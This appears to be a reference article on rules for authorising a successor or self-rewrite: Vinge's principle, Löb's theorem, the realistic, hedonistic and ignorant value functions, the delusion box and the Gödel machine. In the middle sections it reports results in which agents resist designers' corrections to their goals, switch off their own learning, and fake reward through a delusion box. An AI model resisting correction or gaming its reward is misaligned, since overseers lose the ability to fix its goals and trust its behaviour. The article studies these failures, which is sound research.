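# Proof-based and expected-utility tests for authorising a successor agent, and what they assume the present agent can assess

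## The question and the ideas it needs

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build another agent to act in its place, needs a rule for deciding when to do so. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, has produced several such rules. Some compare expected utilities, some require a formal proof that the change is an improvement or is safe, and others rely on confidence in the successor's probabilities or on its test results. All of them are difficult to apply because a candidate is usually worth approving when it knows more, or can compute more, than the agent that has to approve it.

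The present agent is the one that decides now, and a successor is any agent that acts after the decision, whether a new machine or the present agent's own later or rewritten self. To authorise a successor is to choose to give it control when the present agent could have refused. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue for treating new machines and later selves together. Such an agent's future self is part of its environment, so building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals fixed over time are much the same problem. They compare this problem to royal succession. The present agent has all the power at first, because it determines what the successor will be, but little afterwards, because the successor is more capable.

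A successor can be better placed in two ways. A scout who goes ahead will see ground that the sender cannot see. An accountant may work from the same ledgers that lie on the owner's desk, and bring only the hours and the skill to add them up. Ordinary decision theory copes well with the scout: list what he might see, and work out the best response to each case. The accountant is harder, since whatever he finds already follows from papers the owner has. Most of the difficulties in this subject are of the accountant's kind. (Whether the present agent can state its goals at all is a further problem, and most of the schemes discussed here take the goal as given.)

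### Vinge's principle

The name honours Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor returned the story, saying that nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So people who cannot play at that level, including the program's own developers, cannot predict its moves.

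The same argument rules out the most obvious test for a successor, which is to simulate it and see what it does. If the present agent could run the successor's program on every situation that might come up, it would know all the successor's choices in advance and could make them itself, so handing over would not improve its decisions. The interesting cases are those where the present agent cannot run this simulation.

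A reader's comment beneath the Arbital entry objects that one could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but the commenter accepts that a time limit changes matters, and the present agent always has one because it must decide before the successor acts. Very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses are an exception, because the best play may already be common knowledge, in which case a stronger player cannot surprise anyone. So an agent must *usually* approve a successor without knowing which actions it will choose.

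The present agent can still reason about a system whose exact outputs it cannot foresee, which is called Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, decided to run it after looking at how it searched the tree of possible continuations. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* says they had reached a well-founded but abstract belief that it was trying to win and going about it effectively. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans the route to an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and trusts a later self to fill in the rest.

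In formal work, the principle also limits what a theorem may assume. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the requirement that a result about trust allow for the possibility that the trusting party cannot predict what the trusted party will do. In a logical setting, the successor's actions therefore appear only inside quantifiers. A proof may use the statement "for every action b, if the successor outputs b, then b achieves the goal", but it may not depend on a list of the outputs.

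### Three kinds of assessment

A probabilistic forecast of the successor's actions does not settle how good it is to have the successor act. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with a thought experiment. At every turn, an observer gives a probability distribution over Deep Blue's next move, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its move at random from that distribution. The observer's forecast is the same for both players at every turn, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

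The difference is clearest when a move surprises the observer. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought improbable, he should conclude that it is probably good and lower his own hopes of winning, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. Calibration doesn't help either, because assigning 5 per cent to each of twenty legal moves is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win.

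This reference therefore separates three things that the present agent might be able to assess about a successor. The division does not come from the literature.

The present agent might assess three things about a successor. The first is its actions, meaning what it will do in a given situation or how likely it is to take each action. The second is the value of letting it act, given as a single estimate of how well things will go if it has control. The third is its decision rule, where the present agent uses a description of how the successor chooses to show that whatever it chooses will achieve some goal.

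For Deep Blue, these would be the next move, the chance that it wins the game, and a demonstration that its search procedure never misses a forced mate in three. It is possible to have one of these without the others. A long record of victories supports a high estimate of value but may reveal nothing about the rule. Demonstrating that the program only makes legal moves establishes something about the rule, but not how likely the program is to win. For each scheme below, the question is which of these assessments the present agent must be able to make before the scheme gives an answer.

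### Expected utility and the two doors

The usual way to put a number on an act is its expected utility. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an act a is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability on the supposition that the agent does a:

E(u | a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome)

The bar means "given that", and an expectation of this form is called a conditional expectation. The rule is to choose the act for which it is highest. The probability of X given a is P(X and a) divided by P(a). As Demski and Garrabrant point out, if an agent is already certain it will not do a, then P(a) is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The agent can therefore compare acts this way only if it gives each of them a probability above zero.

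If the act is to hand over control, one can split the same quantity according to what the successor goes on to do:

E(u | hand over) = Σ P(successor does b | hand over) × E(u | hand over, and successor does b)

This is an identity that any coherent set of probabilities satisfies. An agent that can estimate the left-hand side directly therefore doesn't need to forecast the successor's actions to work out the right-hand side. The identity also shows how Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ. For a single move b, the first factor is the same for both, but the second differs because Deep Blue's choice of b is evidence that b is good.

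A small example will recur throughout. The present agent can take 60 for certain, or it can hand over to an agent B. B will pick one of two doors after a computation that the present agent cannot run. The right door pays 100 and the wrong one pays 0. Let c be the present agent's credence, meaning its degree of belief from 0 to 1, that B picks correctly if it gets control. Then

E(u | hand over) = 100 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 100c

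and handing over is better exactly when c exceeds 0.6.

Which door B will pick does not enter into it. Suppose the present agent's credences are these:

| | B picks left | B picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Left door pays | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Right door pays | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The two cells in which B is correct add up to 0.9, so handing over is worth 90 and the present agent should do it, even though left and right are equally likely and it cannot forecast which B will choose. If a coin replaced B, every cell would be 0.25. Left and right would still be equally likely, but handing over would be worth 50, so the present agent should keep its 60. A proof that B's decision rule always selects the paying door would also settle the decision, but a proof that B always completes its computation before choosing would not be enough by itself.

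The arithmetic does not show where c comes from, and the standard theory is of limited help because it assumes logical omniscience. A reasoner with coherent probabilities assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the result of every computation. Suppose that arithmetic determines which door pays and that the present agent has B's source code. A logically omniscient agent would then know B's choice and whether it was correct, so c would be 0 or 1 and the agent would not need B. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point that a logically omniscient agent who knows its future self will act rationally already knows which optimal policy it will follow. A credence of 0.9 in B makes sense only for a reasoner that has not worked everything out, and the standard theory does not describe such reasoners.

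In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares objected that expected-utility maximisation, as a model of self-improving agents, fails to reflect Vinge's principle, according to the abstract in *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper. They turned instead to agents that reason about successors by formal proof. They thought it unlikely that real agents would ever act on proofs alone, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

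### Proof, consistency and Löb's theorem

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter from a logic course, defines a formal theory as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. The theories that matter here are axiomatisable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine which sentences are axioms. Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the natural numbers, is the standard example. A theory T proves a sentence φ when a finite deduction leads from the axioms to φ.

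Deductions are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and a sentence about numbers, abbreviated □φ, can express that T proves φ. If T is as strong as Peano arithmetic, □ obeys three conditions. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. And T proves that □φ implies □□φ.

T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. If ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as "0 is not equal to 0", the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent. T is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, and the one that matters to an agent that will act on what T proves.

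Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, axiomatisable and strong enough for the three conditions to hold, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. The proof uses a sentence G such that T proves that G holds exactly when T does not prove G. Gödel's first theorem shows that a consistent T cannot prove G. That argument can be formalised in T, so T proves "if ¬□⊥, then ¬□G". If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, and hence G, which no consistent T can do.

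A successor whose theory is merely consistent could still act on false theorems. For example, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic yields a theory that proves a falsehood but is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. A weaker theory also cannot prove the consistency of a stronger one, because the stronger theory proves everything the weaker one does and would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So a present agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a successor's set theory is consistent.

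No single sentence of arithmetic can express that T is sound, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, which contains the sentence □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for every φ. Consistency is the instance in which φ is ⊥, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove this instance if T is consistent. Martin Löb determined which other instances T can prove in 1955, while answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ.

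The derivation from Gödel's theorem is short. LessWrong's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* and PlanetMath's *Löb’s theorem* both give versions of it.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves the contrapositive, ¬φ → ¬□φ.
2. Add ¬φ to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory T + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, that is, it proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, and this equivalence is elementary enough for T + ¬φ to prove it. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency.
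4. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬φ is inconsistent. But if adding ¬φ to T produces a contradiction, then T proves φ.

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. "If Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" seems like something that anyone who relies on Peano arithmetic should grant. Yet Peano arithmetic proves this conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself. In general, T proves an instance of its own soundness schema only when it also proves the statement in question, which makes the instance redundant.

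In the door example, suppose B picks a door only when it has found a proof in T that the door pays. A present agent that also reasons in T would want to prove "if T proves that the left door pays, then it does", and the same for the right. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that both doors pay, and since only one does, T would be inconsistent. This is why agents that act only on proofs in T have difficulty trusting successors of the same kind, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Probabilistic reasoners may have less difficulty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoners, and they use this as the starting point for their tiling theorems, which give conditions under which expected-utility agents do not want to change themselves.

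## Expected-utility agents that can rewrite their policy or their goals

An expected-utility agent can decide whether to accept a rewrite without a proof, provided it can predict what would happen with the rewritten agent in charge. It compares that future with the alternative and chooses the better one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison precise, to formalise an older argument that capable agents will protect their own goals. Its results depend on which utility function is used to score the future, and on which policy the agent expects to be making the choices in it.

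### The argument for goal preservation

The older argument comes from Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) claims that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), summarises the reasoning. A change to an agent's software affects everything the agent does afterwards, so a more efficient algorithm is a permanent gain, but a slight change of goal may be a permanent loss by the agent's present standards. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist persuades an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them, and from then on the agent works against what it used to value. An agent that judges such a change beforehand, by its present goals, will refuse it, and has good reason to study its own workings closely before it alters anything.

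Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent rewriting by giving a system an aversion to changing itself, because it could build a second machine to run the altered program. He also allowed three exceptions to goal preservation:

- A utility function may refer to itself. If utility is the length of time for which the stored function has the value zero, the way to do well is to overwrite the stored function.
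- A very large utility function takes up storage, and the agent may do better to delete parts it never expects to use.
- In a conflict, an agent may gain by adding a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and showing this to its opponent, since the threat of revenge is then credible.

### The model

Everitt and colleagues work in general reinforcement learning, where at each step the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and the agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible next percept. The framework is general in that it does not assume that the latest percept contains everything relevant, or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

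A utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores of all future steps, multiplying the score k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For an agent that cannot modify itself, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ V(h′) ]

where h′ is the history once the next percept has arrived, and V(h′) is the value of carrying on from there.

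To allow self-modification, Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts. One part acts on the world and the other determines what the agent will be at the next step. In the policy version of the model, the second part is a name, such as the text of a program, for the policy that will choose the next action. The model uses names because a policy assigns an action to every history, and there are always more policies than actions. In the utility version, the second part installs a new utility function, and the later self then acts optimally for that function. Choosing a utility function instead of a policy hardly restricts the agent, since any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action matches the policy.

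Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. A program that improves its estimates with experience still follows one policy, because the policy already specifies what to do after each possible experience.

The model also assumes that utility functions and beliefs are *modification-independent*, meaning that neither the score of a history nor the probability of a percept depends on how the agent has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption about beliefs as mainly technical, but together the two assumptions exclude all three of Omohundro's exceptions. A utility function cannot refer to its own stored copy, deleting part of that copy frees no resources the agent could use, and an opponent cannot react to seeing the function. The theorems below therefore do not show that agents would preserve their goals in those cases.

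### Three ways to value a rewrite

Write u_now for the utility function the agent has when it decides, and u_new for the one its action installs. Write π for the policy under evaluation and π_new for the policy that will actually be in charge after the action. V(h′; π) is the value at h′ of letting π choose from there. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_new(h′) + γ V(h′; π) ]

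Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V(h′; π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ V(h′; π_new) ]

The hedonistic value function evaluates each future step with the utility function the agent will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic value functions use the agent's present utility function throughout. The ignorant one is calculated as if policy π will keep choosing the agent's actions even after the agent modifies itself, whereas the realistic one uses the policy that the modification installs.

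Suppose an agent's future is worth 10 by its present utility function if the agent stays as it is. It could instead adopt a function that gives every history the top score of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future would then be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 by the new function. But the rewritten agent would have no reason to do anything useful, and its future would be worth only 2 by the present function.

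| Value function | Keep the present function | Adopt the new one | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Adopt |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent adopts the new utility function because it scores future outcomes with that function. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to keep its present policy and earn 10 either way. If it breaks the tie in favour of the rewrite, it gets 2. Only the realistic agent compares the 10 it would earn without the rewrite with the 2 it would earn after it.

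Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic failure with a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent that finds the bug will use it, and will then have no reason to play well. A realistic agent will not use it, because its later self would play worse.

### What the theorems establish

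For hedonistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy in every environment, because it achieves a value of 1/(1 − γ) and no policy can achieve more. They note that an equivalent theorem holds even when a hedonistic agent correctly predicts how its rewritten self will behave. In the example, such an agent would still be comparing 100 with 10.

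For ignorant agents, two policies that differ only in one self-modification provably have the same value. The agent is therefore indifferent to the modification and might damage itself by accident. In both cases, some optimal policies perform arbitrarily badly by the original utility function.

The theorem for realistic agents covers every optimal policy. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later installs will make choices that are just as good, by the original utility function, as those the initial policy would have made. The argument goes one step at a time:

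1. Take a candidate successor that would choose badly, by the original function, after some percept that might come next.
2. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so this one bad choice lowers the candidate's expected value.
3. Keeping the initial policy would avoid the loss, because that policy chooses well after every percept.
4. An optimal agent therefore does not install the candidate. Whatever it does install chooses optimally at the next step, where the same argument applies again.

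The guarantee covers only histories that can arise from the agent's actual choices, so a successor may have bad plans for situations it will never reach. It may also be a different program from the original, as long as its choices are equally good.

Bill Hibbard had already proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict increase in value never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict increase, so their agent may break ties in any way. The difference matters because Hibbard's result establishes only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which they point out is also true of ignorant agents.

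"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modifications and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. No single theorem states this equivalence, but it fairly summarises the four combinations the model allows. The agent can score the future with its current utility function or with later ones, and it can forecast the future using its old policy or the new one. Only the combination of the current utility function and the new policy rules out harmful rewrites.

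"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by this standard, and they list cases where it is the wrong standard. If the designers specified the utility function badly and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If the designers meant the agent to revise its utility function as it learns about their values, it will have a reason to make itself stop learning. It may also remove a built-in tendency to explore, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

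### The Simpleton Gambit and the delusion box

A rewrite can also destroy the agent's ability to act well. This is the subject of Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, which appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history. They consider four kinds:

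- a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the reward in its percepts;
- a goal-seeking agent, which gets its utility once, on reaching a goal;
- a prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for predicting its next percept correctly;
- a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

Orseau and Ring pose these agents a dilemma called the Simpleton Gambit. A Nobel laureate whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, whichever you prefer, but as intelligent as a stone. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser should accept, because the offer by definition yields more utility than anything else it could do. But if it has misjudged the offer, it will get very little utility and be unable to do anything about it.

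This is compatible with the theorem about realistic agents. Everitt and colleagues regard the value functions in Orseau and Ring's paper as equivalent to their realistic one. A realistic agent has no separate reason to remain capable, and it will give up its abilities if its present utility function scores the result highly enough. Ring and Orseau write in the companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, that a notion of mortality emerged in the first study because an agent could change its code so that it could no longer optimise its utility function.

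The companion paper gives each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it alter its percepts before it receives them. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward permanently to 1. It does this, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself observations that satisfy its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent makes its percepts easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from percepts it has written itself.

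Judging the future by the present utility function does not stop a reinforcement-learning agent from changing the percepts that the function scores, because doing so leaves the function itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover such cases.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. In one special case, the code can only be the original or a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to zero. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because with the delusion box it gets full reward at every step for as long as its code is intact. Ring and Orseau offer most of their claims as "statements" with supporting "arguments", which are less rigorous than the theorems of Everitt and colleagues.

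### What the present agent has to know

The condition for harmless self-modification requires the present agent to assess its successor. In the realistic formula, this assessment is the term V(h′; π_new). To calculate it, the present agent needs to know what the successor would do at h′, then after each percept that might follow, and so on. The model provides no way to estimate this value without a complete prediction of the successor's policy.

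The decision in the numerical example depends on the present agent correctly valuing the rewritten agent's future at 2. If it wrongly put the value at 12, it would choose the rewrite using the same formula and lose 8. The theorem excludes this mistake by assuming exact expectations. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that might find a way to modify itself must be able to predict the consequences.

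Vinge's principle is that an agent usually cannot make such predictions about a more capable successor, and the model cannot represent a successor of that kind. In the two-door example, the model would give the present agent unlimited computation, so it would know which door B will pick, for example the left one. The agent's belief about what lies behind a door does not depend on which policy picked it. If the agent thinks the two doors equally likely to pay, the left door is worth 50 to it even when B picks, so it keeps its 60. It can't also have a credence of 0.9 that B will choose correctly, which is why the model fails for the accountant described earlier. The model can represent the scout, a B that looks behind the doors first, because B's choice then depends on a percept and the agent can work out the best response to each percept.

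For the same reason, no successor in the model is worth more than the present agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that never modifies itself can always achieve the highest possible value. They would like to allow useful rewrites, such as a faster program with essentially the same behaviour, and they see it as an advantage that their utility functions need not penalise self-modification. But computing time does not affect value in the model, so a faster program is worth at most as much as the old one.

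They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows the effect of each. They argue that the first assumption is safe because a less capable agent would have fewer opportunities to modify itself. But a less capable agent would also forecast less well, and the theorem does not cover bad forecasts. They name the second assumption as the one to relax next, so that agents would have to learn what their modifications do. They also treat agents as perfectly rational, and suggest that agents approach this limit as their intelligence increases. At that limit, though, the present agent and its successor reason equally well, so the question of whether to trust a better reasoner does not arise.

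Other work drops some of these idealisations. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers agents with limited computing resources that must judge whether more would be worth having. He proposes that such agents learn models of themselves, and that their designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure, because ethical properties of AI systems are hard to prove. A later theorem about updateless agents allows for uncertainty about the agent's own computations. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, start from a model similar to Orseau and Ring's, but their agents approve a modification only if they can find a proof that it is, in a certain sense, safe. They describe this design as very similar to the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected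 utility.

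## The Gödel machine: rewriting only on a proof of higher expected utility

The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues values a rewrite by predicting everything the rewritten agent would do. A Gödel machine uses the same standard, the expected utility of the future according to its present utility function, but it rewrites itself only once it has a formal proof that the rewrite would increase this expected utility. Schmidhuber proposed the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003), a version of which appeared as a book chapter in 2007.

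Schmidhuber asks for proof because trials would take too long. A machine would have to run a program for a lifetime to measure how much reward it earns over a lifetime, so it could test only one candidate. A proof can settle the comparison beforehand, and a finished proof is quick to check. Unlike the model of Everitt and colleagues, the Gödel machine also takes computing time into account, so a faster program can be worth more than a slower one.

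### The program and its axioms

The machine lives for T time steps. Its state s is the whole content of its memory, including its inputs, its outputs and its own software. Its goal at any time is to maximise

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and Env is the state of the environment. This is the expected total of the rewards still to come. The designer may substitute any other utility function that a formula can express, such as one that scores the worst case.

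The initial software runs two parts side by side. The first is a policy for dealing with the environment, and it can be any existing learning algorithm. The second, a proof searcher, runs small programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Schmidhuber proves that if one of these programs would find a proof in n steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of n steps. The constant may be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰, so the constant is about 10²⁰.

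The searcher reasons from six groups of axioms:

- *Hardware:* how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- *Rewards and costs:* what computations and outputs cost, and which inputs count as reward.
- *Environment:* what the designer knows about how the environment responds, for example a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
- *Uncertainty:* standard arithmetic and probability theory, with rules for handling strings of symbols.
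- *Initial state:* the software the machine starts with, including the proof searcher.
- *Utility:* the formula for u.

Software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since a program can include instructions for printing its own text. The proof searcher can also read part of the memory, such as a recent input, and add what it finds to a proof as a time-stamped theorem. Schmidhuber points out that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

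### The target theorem and the switch

As it searches, the machine stores a candidate rewrite under the name *switchprog*. This is a program that, once started, may overwrite the machine's software, including the proof searcher. Before the machine starts it, the searcher must prove a *target theorem* about some specific time t₁ in the near future:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

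The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1, control passes to *switchprog*. If it is 0, the present software carries on, so the policy keeps acting and the searcher keeps looking for other rewrites. The switch then works as follows:

1. The searcher completes a proof whose last line is a target theorem for the current *switchprog*.
2. The machine checks that it still has time to set the bit before t₁. If not, it does not switch.
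3. It sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts *switchprog*.
4. *Switchprog* may now change everything except the few parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

The theorem refers to a later time because checking a proof and setting the bit take time. Nothing else can set the bit or start *switchprog*, and the instructions for writing proofs permit only valid steps.

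Suppose that keeping the present software for good is worth 50, adopting a rewrite X is worth 60, and waiting for the searcher to find a better rewrite is worth 75 after subtracting the utility lost during the search. A greedy rule would adopt X because 60 exceeds 50. But leaving the bit at 0 lets the search continue and is therefore worth 75, so the target theorem for X is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

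### What the optimality theorem establishes

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, then for every rewrite the machine carries out after proving a target theorem, starting the current *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the value of leaving the bit at 0 already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The only remaining step is to show that a target theorem is true if the machine has proved it.

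That last step requires the axioms to be sound, at least for target theorems. Consistency is not enough, because axioms about the environment can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

The optimality is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search procedure. A better rewrite may exist whose value cannot be proved from the axioms, or whose proof is too long to find in the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber accepts both limits, and notes that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove any target theorem. It then keeps its initial software forever, and satisfies the optimality theorem trivially because it never makes a change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related limit on gates, which are procedures that always halt and either accept or reject a proposed successor. They show that no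 gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt changes because trials went well, and his own earlier systems did too. Those systems used a "success-story algorithm", which let a learner modify itself and later undid the changes that had not led to faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past success does not necessarily lead to provably optimal changes.

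The machine may even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better by its present one. It will therefore reject a bogus function that assigns high scores to everything, which the realistic agent also rejects. The machine may also make itself stupid. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, it can prove that deleting its proof searcher raises expected utility, and then delete it. This is a version of the Simpleton Gambit that the machine accepts only with a proof.

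### Proof in place of calculation

Hibbard observes that the Gödel machine is still an expected-utility maximiser. It switches to another program only after proving that switching has higher expected utility than carrying on. It fits his general framework for utility-maximising agents, except that it "requires proof instead of mere calculation". While it searches for a proof, its policy part can also be an ordinary utility maximiser.

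Hibbard adds that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities. The machine has to start from a prior distribution over environments and an assumption about how reliable its memory is. He considers these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He seems right about the premises, although a proof does rule out mistakes between the premises and the conclusion. The axioms still have to give the machine a way to assess how good it would be to have the successor in charge.

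Proof has one advantage over the calculation in the realistic value function. The machine needs to establish only which of two utilities is higher, and it may be able to do so without calculating either. Schmidhuber imagines an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that setting off now is at least as good as staying, and work out the details later. (This example uses a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >.) Such a proof does not require forecasting everything the successor will do, so the design is compatible with Vinge's principle.

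### What the machine must know about B

Return to the two doors, and suppose that the machine's present policy is to take the 60. *Switchprog* is a short program that passes control to B. Let c be the probability that B picks correctly, k the cost of running B, and v the value of leaving the switchbit at 0. The target theorem becomes

100c − k > v

To prove it, the machine needs axioms that imply all of the following:

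1. One door pays 100, the other pays 0, and the safe option pays 60.
2. *Switchprog* does start B, and B's choice does open the door it names.
3. B finishes before the offer lapses, and running it costs no more than k.
4. Carrying on with the present software is worth no more than v.
5. B picks the paying door with probability at least c.

The fourth item has no counterpart in the original example, where the only alternative was the 60. If the offer lapses immediately after t₁, v is 60, and with a running cost of 5 the machine should switch when c exceeds 0.65. Suppose instead that the offer stays open and the searcher has an even chance of finding a program that always picks correctly and has no running cost. If the search fails, the machine can still take the 60, so v is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, and c must exceed 0.85. A machine that cannot put an upper limit on the value of what its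 own search might find cannot prove the target theorem.

The fifth item depends on what the machine has in memory, because the expectation in u is conditional on the machine's whole state. If this state includes B's program and the arithmetic that determines which door pays, logical omniscience again makes c either 0 or 1, and the machine has to prove that B is correct. Sometimes it can do this without knowing which door B will open. For example, if the left door pays when a certain very large number is prime, and B runs a standard primality test, the machine could prove that the test always gives the right answer and hand over to B.

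If B is a separate machine whose program is not in memory, c can lie between 0 and 1, but an environment axiom must then determine it. For example, an axiom could state that B's answers are independent draws with an unknown success rate, and that every rate is equally likely at the start. If the machine has seen B succeed in 18 of 20 earlier cases, it can prove that c is 19/22, or about 0.86. The proof is valid, but it assumes that B's success rate is the same in this case as in the earlier ones. Whoever wrote the axioms made that assumption, and the machine has not assessed it.

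### Whether the Löbian obstacle applies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in 2013 for agents that act only when they can prove that the action achieves a goal stated in logic. In Hibbard's account of their result, such an agent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. The Gödel machine's target theorem instead compares two expected utilities and involves no claim about the consistency of any theory, so whether the obstacle arises depends on the rewrite.

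*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its own source code has the same difficulty showing that its later proofs will be sound.

Suppose a rewrite improves the Gödel machine's policy and leaves the proof searcher running on the same axioms A. The rewrite's value depends partly on later switches that the machine has not yet found. The machine cannot conclude that these switches will be good just because it will make them only after A proves that they raise expected utility. That conclusion requires A to prove statements of the form "if A proves that this switch raises expected utility, then it does". By Löb's theorem, A proves such a statement only if it also proves that the switch raises expected utility.

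Schmidhuber writes that proving a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later self-changes it affects. This correctly describes what a target theorem means, since the theorem compares entire futures. It does not explain how the machine could prove such a theorem when those futures contain unknown switches.

The difficulty disappears if the successor's later proofs make no difference. Schmidhuber describes an environment that gives the highest reward for pressing a lever repeatedly. The machine's initial policy is a very general method by Marcus Hutter, which begins with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever, and no later switch could improve on that.

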